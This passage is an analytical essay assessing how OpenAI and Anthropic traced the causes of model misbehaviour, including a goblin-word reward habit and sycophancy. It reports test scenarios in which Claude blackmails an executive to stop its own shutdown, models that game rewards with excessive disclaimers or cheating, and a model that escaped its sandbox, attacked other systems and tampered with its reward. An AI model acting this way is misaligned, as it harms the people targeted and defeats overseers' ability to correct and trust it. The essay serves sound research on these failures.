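The company's trial with a small number of users was unlikely to reveal this. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that counts such ratings. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial seemed to like it.

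An ablation, in which one retrains the model without some of the changes, could separate these explanations. If the update had consisted of just three changes, there would be eight combinations to compare, including the old model with none of the changes and the new one with all three. If OpenAI kept the three models from its individual tests, it could measure their sycophancy to see whether any single change was enough. Only the three pairs would need new training runs. OpenAI's account includes no results of this kind, so the share due to each change remains unknown. For memory, the company reports only that it made sycophancy worse in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect.

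### Finding the goblin reward

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an investigation that began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The company was checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

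Goblin mentions increased more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and the system prompt for one of these, Nerdy, asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. However, the figures don't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training, since a model told to be playful might mention goblins more often anyway. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores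 to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Comparing responses to the same task controls for the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high rewards. It doesn't separate the effect of the word from that of the style around it, since responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. One could check by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the response again, much as Nautiyal used pairs of sentences that differ in one word. OpenAI reports no such check, and doesn't say how much higher the scores were. Even if the reward favoured only the playful style, the goblin habit could have spread, because reinforcement learning often reinforces every token in a high-scoring response.

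This didn't explain why the model also mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt, since OpenAI had applied the reward only when that prompt was present. The company therefore tracked the mentions during training, both with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses.

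Training that made the word more likely in every context would produce this pattern. Tripling the odds of "goblin" everywhere would raise a rate of 2% with the prompt to about 5.8%, and a rate of 0.02% without it to 0.06%. But some other reward or dataset that encouraged goblins under all prompts would produce the same pattern. Repeating the reinforcement learning without the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

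Later events don't settle the question either. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. If later models stop mentioning goblins, either or both of the training changes could be responsible. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's conversations fell in mid-March, which OpenAI attributes to retiring the personality. Moving Nerdy users to the other settings would cut total mentions by about two thirds without any change to the model.

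### From one model's rollouts to the next model's data

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI explains this with a feedback loop between reinforcement learning and SFT. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happen to mention goblins. Goblins then appear more often in the model's rollouts. Developers use some of these rollouts as SFT data, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins.

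A simple model of the loop shows what it could do over several generations. Let $x_n$ be the goblin rate of the $n$th model in a series. A share $s$ of the next model's SFT responses comes from this model, and the rest come from sources with a goblin rate of $b$. Suppose SFT gives the new model the average rate of its data, and reinforcement learning then multiplies that rate by $m$. The new model's final rate is

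$$x_{n+1} = m\,\big(s\,x_n + (1-s)\,b\big)$$

If $b$ = 0.1%, $s$ = 0.5 and $m$ = 3, the first model, which has no predecessor, starts reinforcement learning at 0.1% and ends at 0.3%. The next three models end at 0.6%, 1.05% and 1.7%. The rate keeps growing whenever $m$ times $s$ is above 1, at least while goblins are rare. If only a fifth of the SFT responses came from the previous model, the rate would level off at 0.6%.

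Now suppose the company removes the reward before training the third model, so that reinforcement learning no longer affects the rate. The SFT data already mention goblins in 0.35% of responses, and the model ends at 0.35%, three and a half times the original rate. Comparing its checkpoints would correctly show that, within this model, the whole increase came from SFT, but the extra goblins are in the SFT data only because of reinforcement learning on two earlier models.

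If the company instead cleaned the SFT data back to 0.1% and kept the reward, the third model would end at 0.3%. To bring the rate back to 0.1%, the company would have to both clean the data and remove the reward. OpenAI's decision to do both therefore makes sense as a remedy, even though it makes the cause harder to isolate.

Because of this loop, a model's training history includes the training of the earlier models that wrote some of its data. To measure the total effect of the Nerdy reward, a company would have to train the first affected model again without it, then collect new data for each later model from its retrained predecessor. With less work, a company can record which model wrote each SFT response and which rewards that model had received. These records would at least show where to look when a habit appears in a model that was not rewarded for it.

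The published evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the reward. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Further investigation also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples it found or how many came from earlier models' rollouts. GPT-5.5 also started training before OpenAI had found the cause. If its reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward, that reward could have directly caused some or all of GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins.

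Filtering out creature words may also leave part of the habit in place. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that training one language model on another's output effectively teaches it to be the same kind of entity. If so, responses that never mention goblins could still pass on the playful character that leads a model to mention them. The argument is theoretical, but it is consistent with experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, in which political leanings passed from one model to another through answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

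OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex to stop the model from mentioning goblins. The instruction reduces how often users see these mentions but doesn't remove the tendency from the model's weights, so the mention rate in Codex is weak evidence of whether the underlying cause is gone.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail in tests

Some of Anthropic's tests put a model in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learns that the company is about to decommission it and that the man responsible is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose the affair unless he stops the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

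In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail behaviour. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it. Other parts of post-training, such as training for capabilities, might have generalised badly. Or the model might have picked up expectations about how AI systems behave during pretraining, and the safety training might not have covered situations like this one. They concluded that the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, whereas the blackmail test lets it act on its own.

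Perhaps the best evidence for this is a baseline that the researchers don't emphasise. They fine-tuned base models on a small set of ordinary conversations, mainly to teach them the chat format. These models had no reinforcement learning of their own, yet they resorted to blackmail more than 60% of the time, so the behaviour didn't require a faulty reward in the model's own training.

The conversations used for this baseline came from a production reinforcement learning run, so another Claude model, already post-trained, had presumably written the responses. The baseline could therefore have picked up a tendency which that model had learned from its rewards, as in the goblin loop. This seems less likely than a pretraining origin, because the conversations were generic and few, but using responses written by people would have ruled it out.

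A companion post, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, also tests whether the safety training caused the misaligned behaviour. The researchers put a model of the same class as Claude Haiku through a smaller version of post-training that focused on alignment data. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off. If rewards in that data had encouraged blackmail, the rate should have risen.

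The evidence against capability training as a cause is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning from four different starting points, and the models that started out better aligned remained so throughout. But they chose only environments that target harmlessness (an environment is a task together with its tools and grader), so these runs can't show how reinforcement learning on difficult coding tasks would affect the blackmail rate. Even if pretraining started the behaviour, capability training might have made it more common in the released models. Running the same reinforcement learning with and without the capability environments would test this.

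Another experiment changed the name of the AI in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still fairly high for Claude. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that safety training attached good behaviour to the character of Claude. They think that when the model takes on another character, it treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and draws on what it learned in pretraining about AI in such stories. The result shows that the good behaviour depends partly on the name, but it is weaker evidence about where the bad behaviour came from, because a habit learned in capability training could also appear more often under another name.

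### Whether a successful remedy shows the origin

Most of the remaining evidence comes from testing fixes. Kutasov and colleagues further trained base models on machine-written documents before the usual fine-tuning. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and others were stories about AI characters who act as it describes. Training on a large set of these documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

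They also fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of conversations. The rates in this table are averages over three tests, in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with explicit reasoning about its values | 29 million | 3% |
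| More of this data | 85 million | 1% |
| Claude advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite of the responses | about the same | 19% |

The advice data look nothing like the tests, since the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that was modelled on the tests. As the last row shows, most of the benefit disappeared without the final rewrite, in which Claude revised each response to fit the constitution better.

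These findings are useful for preventing blackmail, but they are weaker evidence of what caused it. Training on good advice could lower the rate whether the tendency came from science fiction, a badly designed coding reward or an earlier model's rollouts, because a remedy can outweigh a cause it doesn't resemble. The same problem arose when Luo and colleagues rewrote SFT examples to change how often a model abstains.

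The stories come closer to testing where the problem came from, because they target the expectations that supposedly caused it. But the comparison model wasn't trained on any extra documents. A stronger control would train on the same amount of fiction about something else, or about kind and ethical humans. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter. Many of the stories show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism. They believe this matters, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

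Anthropic has also stated its conclusion more firmly than these experiments allow. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post on X in which the company says it believes the original source of the blackmail was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The company adds that post-training at the time "wasn't making it worse". The smaller training run supports this claim about post-training for alignment data, but not for post-training as a whole. Nobody tested the claim about internet text by removing such text from pretraining and checking whether the blackmail disappeared. The model might also have learned from stories about humans that people with secrets are easy to threaten.

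Researchers could directly test the effect of stories about hostile AI by pretraining small models with and without them, giving both sets of models the same post-training, and comparing the results. Small models may not be capable enough to carry out the blackmail scenario, but researchers could still measure what the models predict an AI character would do in it.

Anthropic reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has resorted to blackmail in this test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, this result is weak evidence of a deeper change, because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios. The blackmail score alone was not enough to test Anthropic's explanation, because it couldn't distinguish a model that had learned to pass the test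 from one whose general expectations had changed.

### Cheating in training environments

Later in 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed other kinds of misbehaviour to reinforcement learning. In February 2026, during its training, Claude Mythos Preview began to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traced this to training environments whose prompts did mention one. As with the goblins, a habit from one kind of prompt had spread to others. The model also added excessive disclaimers and caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty.

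Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training. This amounts to an experiment, because both continuations began with the same model. Each generated its own rollouts, so comparing them would capture the full effect of the changes to the environments. With one run on each side, the comparison couldn't isolate the contribution of any single environment. Anthropic doesn't say how often the notes appeared before the rollback, or whether any came back.

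In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed the environments. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to incidents it disclosed that July, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

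To see what such flaws can cause, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

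The researchers added the suspected cause and the behaviour appeared, which is more direct evidence about a cause than a remedy can give. The result shows that concentrated training on flawed environments can be enough to produce severe misbehaviour. Flawed environments made up a much smaller share of the production mix, so their effect there may have been far weaker. The comparison with the model before training also doesn't separate the effect of the flaws from that of the additional reinforcement learning. Training a second model for equally long on 80 sound environments would separate them. Anthropic doesn't regard cheating in training as the only cause of the July incidents.

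In one of those incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. For a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic researchers searched models and training data going back to Claude 4 for the origin of this biased reasoning, but found no definitive root cause. Examples of it occurred in reinforcement learning transcripts but didn't become more common during training, which suggested to the researchers that the environments did not directly encourage it. They also found that adding more alignment environments reduced the behaviour, which they think may explain why newer models show less of it. But if some environments reduce biased reasoning, a steady rate during training could mean that others were increasing it by about the same amount.
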